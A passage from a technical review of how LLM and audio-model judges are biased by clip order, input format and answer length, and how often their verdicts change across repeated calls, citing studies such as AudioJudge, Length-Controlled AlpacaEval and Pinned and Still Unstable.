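| GPT-Audio, MOS | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-Audio, speaker | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 56% | none |

With joined clips, GPT-Audio chose the same slot in both orders on nearly every noise pair and on 76% of the MOS pairs. Both rates are well above the 50% that randomness in the verdicts can explain. Sending the clips separately lowered the rates to 61% and 42%, which are compatible with no slot preference in samples this small. When Park and colleagues gave the judge two identical clips, it chose the first clip 10% of the time with joined input and 33% with separate input, so its preference for the second slot weakened but probably didn't disappear.

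The verdicts did not become more accurate, however. For the noise pairs with separate input,

$$a = \frac{0.39-0.61/2}{1-0.61} \approx 0.22.$$

GPT-Audio chose the same clip in both orders on about 16 of the 40 pairs, and on about 12 of those it chose the noisy clip. It also chose the neutral clip on about 14 of the 19 emotion pairs where its choice was the same in both orders. The first result alone could be chance, but if GPT-Audio had been choosing at random, a combined split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. It may have detected the difference and attached the wrong letter to each clip, or it may have judged by some other property.

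On the emotion pairs, GPT-Audio's $L$ was almost identical in the two formats, but its accuracy on stable pairs fell from 56% with joined clips to 25% with separate ones. The format seems to have changed which clip the model preferred without changing how often its two verdicts on a pair conflicted, so the same-slot rate does not detect this effect.

Park and colleagues write that the format matters for one judge, GPT-Audio. Sending the clips separately reduced its slot preference on two tasks. But their results show a larger change, in the opposite direction, for Gemini-3-Flash on speaker comparisons. Its same-slot rate rose from 0.17 with joined clips to 1.00 with separate clips, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 50%.

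That result needs checking before anyone relies on it. GPT-Audio also reached exactly 1.00 on the same task, and it would be surprising for two companies' models to choose the same slot both times on all 100 comparisons. This is the only task with three clips per call, so a fault in how the researchers packaged the clips or read the replies may explain the result. The models may also have been unable to distinguish three separate clips.

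Accuracy was higher with joined clips in all eight comparisons, although four of the differences were three points or less. AudioJudge also favours joined input for accuracy. However, joining sometimes coincided with a much stronger slot preference.

The other four judges received only joined clips. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same slot in both orders on every pair in all four tasks. Audio-Flamingo-3 did so on every noise pair and speaker comparison, but on only 10% of the emotion pairs, where it was right 95% of the time. Joining clips therefore doesn't prevent this judge from comparing them, but without a test on separate clips, we can't tell whether joining contributed to its failures on the other tasks.

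When its choice was stable, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct was also right on nearly all the emotion pairs but only about 11% of the noise pairs. Both tasks used the same letters and format, so general confusion about which clip was A can't explain its preference for noise.

### A null result on accuracy

Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried joining the clips, following AudioJudge, and saw no substantial difference in accuracy. They give no figures and don't identify the judges or attributes they tested, so gains on one task could have been cancelled out by losses on another.

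The format can also change order effects a lot while barely changing accuracy, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference. GPT-Audio's accuracy on the MOS pairs was 52% with joined clips and 49% with separate ones, but its same-slot rate was 76% in one format and 42% in the other.

The choice of recordings can matter more than the format. When the clips were sent separately, GPT-4o Audio identified the one with the requested speaking rate 77.6% of the time on Jeon and colleagues' pairs, but 46.9% of the time on those in Manakul and colleagues' AudioJudge. The clips in each of Jeon's pairs had identical words, whereas AudioJudge paired different utterances by one speaker and measured rate in speech sounds per second. The model versions and prompts may have differed too, but the 31-point gap is far larger than the 7 points that joining the clips added.

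### The claim that joining causes position bias

In the July 2025 version of AudioJudge, Manakul and colleagues ran all their bias tests without joining the clips, including the speaking-rate test in which GPT-4o-Audio strongly favoured the second clip. They tested joining only for its effect on accuracy and rankings, and they recommended it. The paper therefore doesn't support Park and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that models trained on single recordings fall back on position when two clips are joined, and who say it identified joined input as a source of this behaviour.

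The later version doesn't support the claim either. In *AudioJudge*, published at a conference in March, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) renamed the fully joined strategy "Full Concatenation" but again ran the bias tests without joining the clips. The evidence that joining can strengthen a slot preference therefore comes from Park and colleagues' results for GPT-Audio, and their results for Gemini suggest the opposite.

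The README for the released *AudioJudge* software lists joined examples and joined test clips as the default for pairwise comparisons. A user who keeps that setting can't rely on the paper's order results, because the researchers measured them in the other format.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments varied format, separator, order and task together. Manakul and colleagues varied the format and the task but measured order effects only for clips sent separately. Park and colleagues measured order effects in both formats, but with one separator and only two judges. Huo and colleagues found large order effects for two Gemini judges when the clips were joined, but did not test separate clips.

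A fuller experiment would give each judge the same pairs in both orders and in several formats. Two formats would send the clips separately, one with text between them and one without. The others would join the clips with silence, a tone or a spoken label, each at two lengths. If switching between audio and text causes the difficulty, removing the text between separate clips should produce most of the gain from joining them. If the model instead benefits from encoding both clips together, only joining them should help.

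Testing these eight packages on four tasks of 200 pairs each would take 12,800 calls per judge, or 38,400 if each prompt is run three times to measure random variation. Using 200 pairs instead of 40 would reduce the 95% margin of error on GPT-Audio's same-slot rate of 0.61 from about 15 percentage points to about 7.

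## Response length, duration and content

Extra words in an answer can repeat earlier sentences, make the same point less concisely, or add new content. Silence can also lengthen a recording without adding words. Experiments on length bias differ in which of these they vary.

| Change | Word count | Playing time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or slower speech | Same | More | Same |
| Repetition | More | More | Same |
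| Wordier phrasing | More | More | About the same |
| New content | More | More | More |

Written answers have no playing time, so the first row applies only to audio. Only new content, in the last row, can justify preferring the longer response, and only if that content is correct and relevant.

### Why the longer answer's win rate isn't enough

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge with no length preference that picks the better answer 90% of the time will choose the longer one in 54 of those 60 pairs and 4 of the other 40, for a total of 58. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly call this a length bias. If the longer answer were better in only 40 pairs, the same judge would choose it in 42, so choosing it in 50 would suggest a bias towards length.

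To separate length from quality, most early studies compared answers of similar quality. Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers, as recounted in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026). Chiang and Lee (2024) used questions that need no calculation because the answer is already in the text. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right. This is stronger evidence of bias, because useful detail can't make up for a wrong answer to such a question.

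People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. GPT-4 and three human annotators judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and the annotators chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish. Watts and colleagues describe both preferences as a slight bias, but the longer answers may have been better. Either way, GPT-4 favoured longer answers no more than the annotators did.

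Another approach is to decide in advance how much an answer needs to contain. Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, such as a request for the capital of Australia or for a one-line shell command. For each, they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and counted every character beyond it as excess. They used this measure to compare 76 chatbots, not judges. The same prompts could isolate the effect of length on a judge by having it choose between the minimal answer and a longer one that adds nothing. But the method works only for questions with a short, settled answer, and people rarely need a judge for those.

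### Padded and truncated answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built two sets of answers to separate length from quality. This is a different paper from the study of position bias with the same main title. In the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding detail and elaboration but no new facts. In the second, a program cut off 25 thorough answers at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of their original length.

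The padding score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that always declared a tie would score 0. The judges received a plain prompt, one that required step-by-step analysis, and one that combined this analysis with a rubric.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step by step | Padding score, steps and rubric | Chose complete over truncated, plain prompt |
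|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer version, Claude favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The sample is only 50 pairs, though, and Claude's score of −0.12 is a margin of six. If there were no ties, a margin that large would arise by chance about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's margin of 12 pairs would arise about 12% of the time, and the margins for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 1% of the time. If many verdicts were ties, the smaller margins would be stronger evidence of a preference.

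In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so these pairs don't test padding as intended. Soumik scored every pair by which answer was actually longer, which put the longer answer in the first slot 34 times and in the second 16 times. A judge that always picked the first slot would therefore score +0.36. But slot preference can't explain the results for the prompt with steps and a rubric, because the judges saw each pair in both orders and a disagreement counted as a tie. With that prompt, Llama and both Gemini models still scored between +0.32 and +0.56.

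GPT-4o's neutrality seems to depend on the prompt. Its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when it had to analyse the answers step by step, and Claude's went from slightly negative to slightly positive. The step-by-step prompt had no rubric, so the rubric's completeness criterion, which may favour longer answers, does not explain these increases. A judge that has to list the strengths of each answer may find more to list in the longer one.

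On the truncated set, every judge strongly preferred the complete answer. This rules out a general bias against longer answers, but it doesn't show that the missing content affected the verdicts, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would make the same choices. The complete answer, which was the expected winner, was also always in the first slot, so its position could have contributed. The padded pairs are therefore the more informative half of the experiment, although no human readers assessed whether the added elaboration was useful.

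A preference for formatting can also be mistaken for a preference for length. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type. Four clearly favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If longer chatbot answers also tend to have more headings and lists, some of this preference will look like a preference for length in a study that records only word counts.

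### Equalising the length of summaries

The summaries in the layout experiment by Zarei and colleagues were all close to a tenth of the length of their articles, but the first drafts often fell short of that target. The median draft had 23% of the target word count for GLM-4.5-Air, 77% for Kimi-K2, 91% for Qwen3-235B and 93% for GPT-OSS-120b. When the four judges compared these drafts, the longer draft won about 74% of decided pairs.

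To equalise the lengths, the researchers used an existing method called Divide-Verify-Refine:

1. A program counts the words in the draft and accepts it if the total is within 10% of the target.
2. If it isn't, the summarising model receives the actual count, the target and the difference, and writes a new version.
3. After five failed attempts, the process restarts in a new conversation with a stated limit of 80% of the real target, and 60% in any later restart.
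4. After 100 attempts, the program keeps the version closest to the target.

Only four of the 800 summaries reached the last step. In pairs of revised summaries, the longer one won about 57% of decided pairs (54.7% to 59.1% across the four judges). Winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers before the revision and about one word longer after it.

The fall from 74% to 57% shows how much the difference in length, and whatever came with it, contributed to the verdicts, but it doesn't measure bias. GLM-4.5-Air took part in half of the pairings, and a summary with less than a quarter of the intended words has probably left out important facts. A careful human reader might also have preferred the longer summary in many of those cases.

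Revision can change content as well as length. Most of the rejected drafts were too short, and the feedback on them invited the model to add more important details, so the loop gave the weakest drafts both more information and more words. When a draft was too long, the model had to choose what to drop. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that the program measures only the word count and can't check whether the meaning is preserved. They also found almost no correlation between the number of revisions and the judges' preferences (0.03 on average). The judges therefore did not systematically favor or penalize heavily revised summaries, though the content of those summaries may still have changed.

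The remaining 57% win rate is hard to interpret. The judges may have slightly preferred length itself, or the longer summaries may have been slightly more informative. A summary at the top of the permitted range can be 22% longer than one at the bottom, which is enough room for another fact. The correlation between length difference and verdict also fell less sharply than the win rate might suggest, from 0.25 to 0.16.

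### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A leaderboard has to evaluate whatever a model produces, so it can't revise the answers and has to correct for length after the verdicts. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that each of the model's answers is better than the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

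AlpacaEval's designers did not originally control for length because, in the data they examined, people favored long answers much as the judge did. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preference, and they could do so with little change to the model. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% if told to be concise and 64.3% if told to give as much detail as possible.

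Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$q = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\operatorname{logistic}(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the two models. The lengths of their answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight the regression gives to length. The function $\tanh$ levels off as the difference grows, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction.

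To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the new predictions over all instructions. Suppose that for one instruction the strength term is −0.5, the instruction term is +0.1 and $\phi$ is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and the predicted chance of a win is

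$$\operatorname{logistic}(-0.5+0.76+0.1) \approx 0.59.$$

With the length term at zero, it is

$$\operatorname{logistic}(-0.5+0.1) \approx 0.40.$$

Correcting for length changes the model from likely winner to likely loser, although its answer and the judge's verdict are unchanged. The corrected figure estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length.

The correction made the leaderboard much harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rates with the concise and detailed instructions became 41.9% and 51.6%, a gap of about 10 points, down from 41. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase was the main published evidence that the correction brought the benchmark closer to human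 judgement, but it is only suggestive because its bootstrap p-value was 0.07.

### When regression removes quality

The regression includes length but no direct measure of what the extra words contribute. If longer answers tend to contain more useful content, the length term will absorb some of the judge's legitimate preference for that content.

A small model shows how. Let $\ell$ be the length feature in the regression, the $\tanh$ term without its weight, and let $c$ be the model's advantage in useful content. Suppose the judge's log-odds include $\lambda\ell+\kappa c$, where $\lambda$ is bias towards length itself and $\kappa$ is the value the judge gives to content. If useful content rises with length, so that $c=r\ell$ plus some unrelated variation, a regression on $\ell$ alone will estimate roughly

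$$\phi \approx \lambda+\kappa r.$$

Setting the length term to zero then removes both parts. In the example above, suppose 0.2 of the length weight of 1 was bias and 0.8 reflected useful content. Removing just the bias would lower the chance of a win from 59% to 55%. The full correction lowers it to 40% because it also removes credit the answer deserved.

The regression also cannot separate the effect of length from a model's general strength if the model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by the same amount. The length term is then constant, and Dubois and colleagues estimate $\phi$ from the way each model's results vary with length across the 805 instructions. They also shrink $\phi$ slightly towards zero to prevent a form of cheating, in which a developer could cut answers short wherever the model was doing badly so that the correction would attribute the poor results to length.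 With the shrinkage, the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

The better match with Chatbot Arena suggests that, across many models, the correction removes more bias than real difference in quality. The correction could still be wrong for a particular model, and Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour long answers.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. To test their explanation, they had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers and then judge them against the originals.

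Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But when the researchers asked only for a thorough answer, the detailed version beat the original, which beat a concise version. These results fit Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 rarely preferred an answer with a padded list. They are good evidence that this judge did not simply reward word count, but weaker evidence that it rewarded useful information, because entropy measures unpredictability and an unpredictable sentence can be useless.

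Hu and colleagues still wanted to stop models from winning by writing longer answers, so they proposed matching lengths instead of adjusting the results. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long answer to AlpacaEval's shorter reference, while human voters preferred the reference. When the reference was about as long as the answer, GPT-4 and the voters made the same choice.

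The researchers also used the benchmark to study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and often makes its answers longer. At three model sizes, the DPO-trained versions improved on both benchmarks, but more on AlpacaEval. Some of the apparent gain therefore came with the longer answers, though a real improvement remained at matched lengths.

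Matching answers by length avoids the regression's assumption about how length affects the verdict, and the judge compares two real answers instead of a hypothetical pair. However, it doesn't account for whether an answer's length suits the question. If a model writes 600 words in reply to a yes-or-no question, matching sets its answer against another of about 600 words, so the model isn't penalized for rambling. A model also gets no credit for writing a long answer when the question needs one. The method also needs references of similar quality in every length range, or a model could gain or lose just by moving into a range with a weaker or stronger reference.

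Regression and matching both estimate which answer would be better at equal length. That is only part of what someone choosing a chatbot needs to know, because a good chatbot also decides how much to write.

### Spoken answers that people rated as ties

Manakul and colleagues tested audio judges for length bias on pairs of spoken chat answers that people had rated as ties. They kept only the pairs in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every judge preferred the longer response more often than the shorter one, and the difference was statistically significant for each (p < 0.01).

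Using ties removes the pairs with an obvious winner, so this is better evidence than a simple count of wins by the longer answer. But the voters compared written conversations, and two answers that are equally good to read may not be equally good to hear. A tie can also mean that a voter saw no clear difference, so the longer answers may still be slightly better on average.

The spoken responses with more words would usually have taken longer to play, so the test can't show whether the judges reacted to the number of words, the playing time or the content. Manakul and colleagues limited the analysis to chat answers for a related reason. In a test of speech quality, a longer response might have a different rhythm or contain words that are harder to pronounce.

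### Silence, repetition and richer wording

Huo and colleagues separated these explanations with 149 pairs of English sentences. The longer sentence in each pair came from Wikipedia, and a person had simplified it to produce the shorter one. In one pair, about other places named Perth, the longer sentence had much the same meaning as the shorter one but about twice as many words. The same synthesiser and voice produced both clips.

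The researchers then made two more versions of each short clip. One had silence added until it lasted as long as the richer clip, and the other repeated the short sentence. In the table, 0.5 means no preference between the clips, and values above 0.5 mean a preference for the first clip named in the heading. Ties count as 0.5, and each figure is an average over both clip orders.

| Judge | Silence added vs concise | Repeated vs concise | Richer vs concise | Richer vs silence added |
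|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSRM | 0.082 | 0.447 | 0.846 | 0.954 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.424 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.502 | 0.471 | 0.701 | 0.661 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.544 |
| SpeechJudge | 0.527 | 0.362 | 0.570 | 0.567 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Silence and repetition brought no advantage on average, while richer wording brought a large one. If the judges simply preferred longer recordings, all of the first three columns would have been higher. Huo and colleagues conclude that the judges give too much weight to rich content, and that playing time alone doesn't explain their preference.

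UniSRM rejected the silent padding so often that it accounts for nearly all of the apparent bias against silence in the average. Without UniSRM, the mean is 0.49. UniSRM's strong preference for the richer clip over the padded one (0.954) probably also reflects both a preference for richer wording and a bias against silence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the general conclusion less well. Its preference for richer speech fell from 0.664 to 0.544 when the short clip was padded with silence to make both clips equally long. Although the same silence gave the short clip almost no advantage over the unpadded version, the drop may mean that Gemini had partly been responding to duration. The other judges' preferences for richer speech changed much less or became stronger.

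SpeechJudge's low figure for richer speech may be misleading, because it favoured the second clip so strongly that most of its verdicts cancelled out across the two orders. If it declared few ties, the figure could not have exceeded about 0.58, and it was 0.57. SpeechJudge may therefore have preferred the richer clip in nearly all the cases where clip order didn't decide the verdict.

The controls also don't cover every way of lengthening a clip. Silence and repetition can both sound like recording faults, so a judge might penalise them even if it favoured longer clips. SpeechJudge's explanations mentioned the repetition 21.8% of the time. The repeated clip lost 78.5% of those comparisons, compared with 59.7% when the explanation didn't mention it. The experiment didn't test slightly slowed speech, which would be a more natural way to add playing time.

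Human listeners showed a much weaker preference for the richer sentences than the judges did. They made 134 judgements of naturalness and speech quality on 18 of the pairs, and their average preference for the richer clip was 0.547. The 95% confidence interval was 0.464 to 0.627, which is compatible with no preference. The judges' mean of 0.71 is well above that interval, as is each judge's individual result except SpeechJudge's.

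Listeners declared ties in about a third of all comparisons in the study, which pulls their average towards 0.5. If the rate was similar here, they chose the richer clip in about 57% of the cases where they named a winner, so ties explain little of the difference between listeners and judges. Because there were only 18 pairs, the listeners may well have had a modest preference for richer speech, but probably not one as strong as most of the judges showed.

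The preference for richer speech appeared mainly when the judges compared two clips directly. When they scored clips one at a time, richer speech had no consistent advantage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to score the concise version higher. Pointwise scoring would avoid this problem, but it can also miss real differences between clips, as the earlier results on speech quality showed.

The judges' explanations gave almost no sign of what influenced their verdicts, so reading them would not have exposed a length bias. In the richness test, Huo and colleagues searched the explanations from Gemini 3.1 Pro, SpeechJudge and UniSRM for words about length. Such words appeared in at most 3% of the explanations, which mostly discussed naturalness and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech).

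### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. Huo and colleagues added a line to Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt telling it to avoid position bias and disregard response length. Its preference for the richer clip fell only from 0.701 to 0.695, equivalent to about one pair out of 149.

The other controls suggest why the instruction failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.502 for clips with added silence and 0.471 for repeated clips, so it had no general preference for length that the instruction could suppress. It favoured richer wording, which the instruction didn't mention. Telling the judge to ignore wording and assess only the sound of the speech would address that preference more directly, but the experiment didn't test such a prompt.

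## Repeated calls and reworded prompts

Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to disregard length barely changed its preference for richer speech, and rerunning the original prompt might have changed it as much. An experimenter needs to know how often a judge's verdicts change under the same prompt to tell whether a new prompt has affected them.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the verdict

The same input can produce different replies even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the token with the highest logit. This is because computers calculate logits with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

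Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Language models add thousands of numbers at a time, with the same kind of rounding. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in different orders and gets 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

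Thinking Machines Lab found that differences in when a graphics processor's parallel cores finish aren't the main reason the order of addition varies, though many people assume they are. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add the parts at the end. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at different times, even though an identical batch would give identical results.

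A small rounding difference in the logits matters only if two tokens are almost tied. If a judge gives its verdict immediately, those tokens have to be "A" and "B". If it writes an explanation first, a near-tie can occur at any word, so a longer explanation gives rounding differences more chances to matter. Once one word differs, the rest of the explanation may change too and lead to a different verdict.

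The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes LMSYS's implementation of this method in SGLang, a program for running language models. The method helps teams that run their own judge, but people who use a judge through a commercial interface depend on what the provider has installed.

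### How often two identical calls disagree

If a judge picks one candidate with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, two independent calls disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

because the first call can pick either candidate and the second can pick the other. When $p$ is 0.9, the calls disagree 18% of the time. When $p$ is 0.6, they disagree 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Even a judge with a strong preference can therefore contradict itself fairly often.

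*Pinned and Still Unstable* measured this kind of disagreement at temperature 0. Ten models answered the prompts in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the judges compared each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. This gave 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval. Each judge made every comparison ten times, always with GPT-4's answer first. The flip rate is the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ, averaged over all comparisons. A change from a winner to a tie also counts as a difference.

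The last column below comes from pointwise scoring on MT-Bench. In that column, a flip is a change in which of two models scores higher on a question, or a change to or from a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
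| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Its 4.94% flip rate comes entirely from the other 12.5%, on which two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time.

These unstable comparisons are probably close calls, but the experiment did not measure closeness separately, and an ambiguous prompt could have the same effect. The 39.6% also partly reflects how the flip rate is calculated. If one run out of ten differs from the rest, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so any comparison that changes at all has a flip rate of at least 20%. The size of the splits is better evidence of real uncertainty. Only 26% of Gemini's unstable comparisons had a single run that differed, while half split three to seven or more evenly. Ten runs will also miss some unstable comparisons, because a judge that picks one answer 95% of the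 time will give ten identical verdicts about 60% of the time.

The four judges had similar flip rates on the comparisons where their verdict changed at all, but the number of such comparisons differed. Of the 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard, Haiku's verdict changed on about 19 and Gemini's on about 625.

### Whether stability belongs to the judge

Krishna Ayyagari's pilot study suggests that the repeat flip rate depends on more than the judge, although his paper describes it as a property of each judge. In the pilot, Haiku compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 prompts, and its flip rate was 2.9%, about 22 times as high as in the main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pilot rates were 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other, only a little above its 4.9% in the main experiment. Pro's rate was therefore two to three times Haiku's in the pilot and 38 times Haiku's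 in the main experiment.

Haiku's pilot figure is imprecise because it is based on six unstable prompts, but a judge that changed its verdict on 19 of 5,000 comparisons would be very unlikely to do so on six of 80. Two answers from related models were probably closer in quality than a recent model's answer and one from 2023. The pilot also took the verdict from free text, whereas the main experiment enforced a fixed reply format.

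Caching may have lowered Haiku's rate too. A provider can store a reply and return it when it receives the same request again, which makes the judge look more stable than it is. Ayyagari didn't turn caching off, but Norman and colleagues did. In their study, Haiku's test-retest reliability was slightly below the average for 17 judges.

Haiku's verdicts may also have been stable because it prefers the second slot. It strongly favoured that slot when it compared news summaries, and here the newer model's answer was always second. If Haiku had the same preference on these prompts, position and quality would often both have favoured the newer model's answer, leaving few verdicts close enough to change.

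This makes the ranking of the judges uncertain, but people using these services still get the repeat flips. Ayyagari measured the effect but not its cause. He lists rounding as a likely source, along with two others that users can't observe. Some models send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers may also run the same model on different generations of hardware.

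### Why other studies report more repeat flips

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports average flip rates of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The instability again varied by question. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight questions with rates above 20%.

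The averages were higher mainly because these runs used a temperature of 1. In a second test at temperature 0, with ten calls per question, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

The two papers also use "flip rate" for different quantities. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* it is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If one run in ten differs, the flip rate is 10% by this definition and 20% by the one in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. By the second definition, the rates at temperature 0 would be between 3% and 6% for GPT-4o-mini and between 9% and 16% for GPT-4.1-mini, which is much closer to the results for Gemini and Claude Sonnet.

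The questions were also harder to judge because the author, Abel Yagubyan, deliberately chose pairs of good answers. The judges gave the two sets average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between calls, so that order may have caused some of the recorded changes in verdict. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes the instability that remains at temperature 0 to the provider's servers, but a judge that always chose the answer in the same position would also split its votes about evenly between two randomly ordered answers.

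Zarei and colleagues repeated their summary comparisons with the order fixed. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely changed their verdicts, but GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120b slightly more. The two less stable judges are reasoning models. GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b samples its tokens at random while it reasons, even with the temperature at 0.

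For GPT-OSS-120b, the amount of reasoning also affected the verdicts. In a version of the test that allowed ties, a pass at the usual medium setting differed from earlier passes on 13.1% of the verdicts that named a winner, compared with 20.4% at the low setting and 22.9% at the high setting. The share of ties fell from 12.7% at low effort to 2.3% at high. Each setting had only one pass, but the differences are large enough that a repeat test should hold reasoning effort fixed along with temperature.

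All these experiments used text judges. Audio models do the same kinds of calculation on the same kinds of server, so rounding can affect their verdicts too, but the text results can't show how often it does.

### When two prompts ask the same question

Two prompts are equivalent if a judge that followed both perfectly would have to return the same verdict on every pair. They need the same criteria, the same weight on each, and the same permitted verdicts. The definition refers to a perfect judge because if prompts counted as equivalent only when real judges gave the same verdicts under both, there could be no rewording flips.

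It can be hard to tell whether rewording a prompt changes the question. Replacing "factually correct" with "accurate" probably doesn't, although a strict reader might call a rounded figure correct but not accurate. With speech, it is easier to change the question by mistake. Replacing "Which clip sounds more natural?" with "Which clip has better quality?" changes it, because a recording of a real person can sound completely natural and still be full of noise.

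Asking a judge to reason first doesn't change which answer is better, so a perfect judge would return the same verdict. But it does change how the judge works, usually to improve the verdict. If the verdict changes, the reasoning may have corrected a mistake, so it makes sense to test such requests separately from changes in wording.

Judges can react to the names an output format gives the verdicts, even though changing "A" and "B" to "1" and "2", for example, should not matter. Claude-v1 reacted to names in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. A format can also change whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict, or how many replies a program can read. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the program failed to find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text replies, mostly because they hit the length limit. With a fixed format, it could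 read almost every reply. Counting unreadable replies as changed verdicts would have produced a large format effect that had little to do with the judge's preferences.

Adding a tie option changes the question. A perfect judge would choose a tie when two answers were equally good, so a change from A to a tie may be right. But adding the option does not justify a change from A to B.

### Agreement under rewording in JudgeSense

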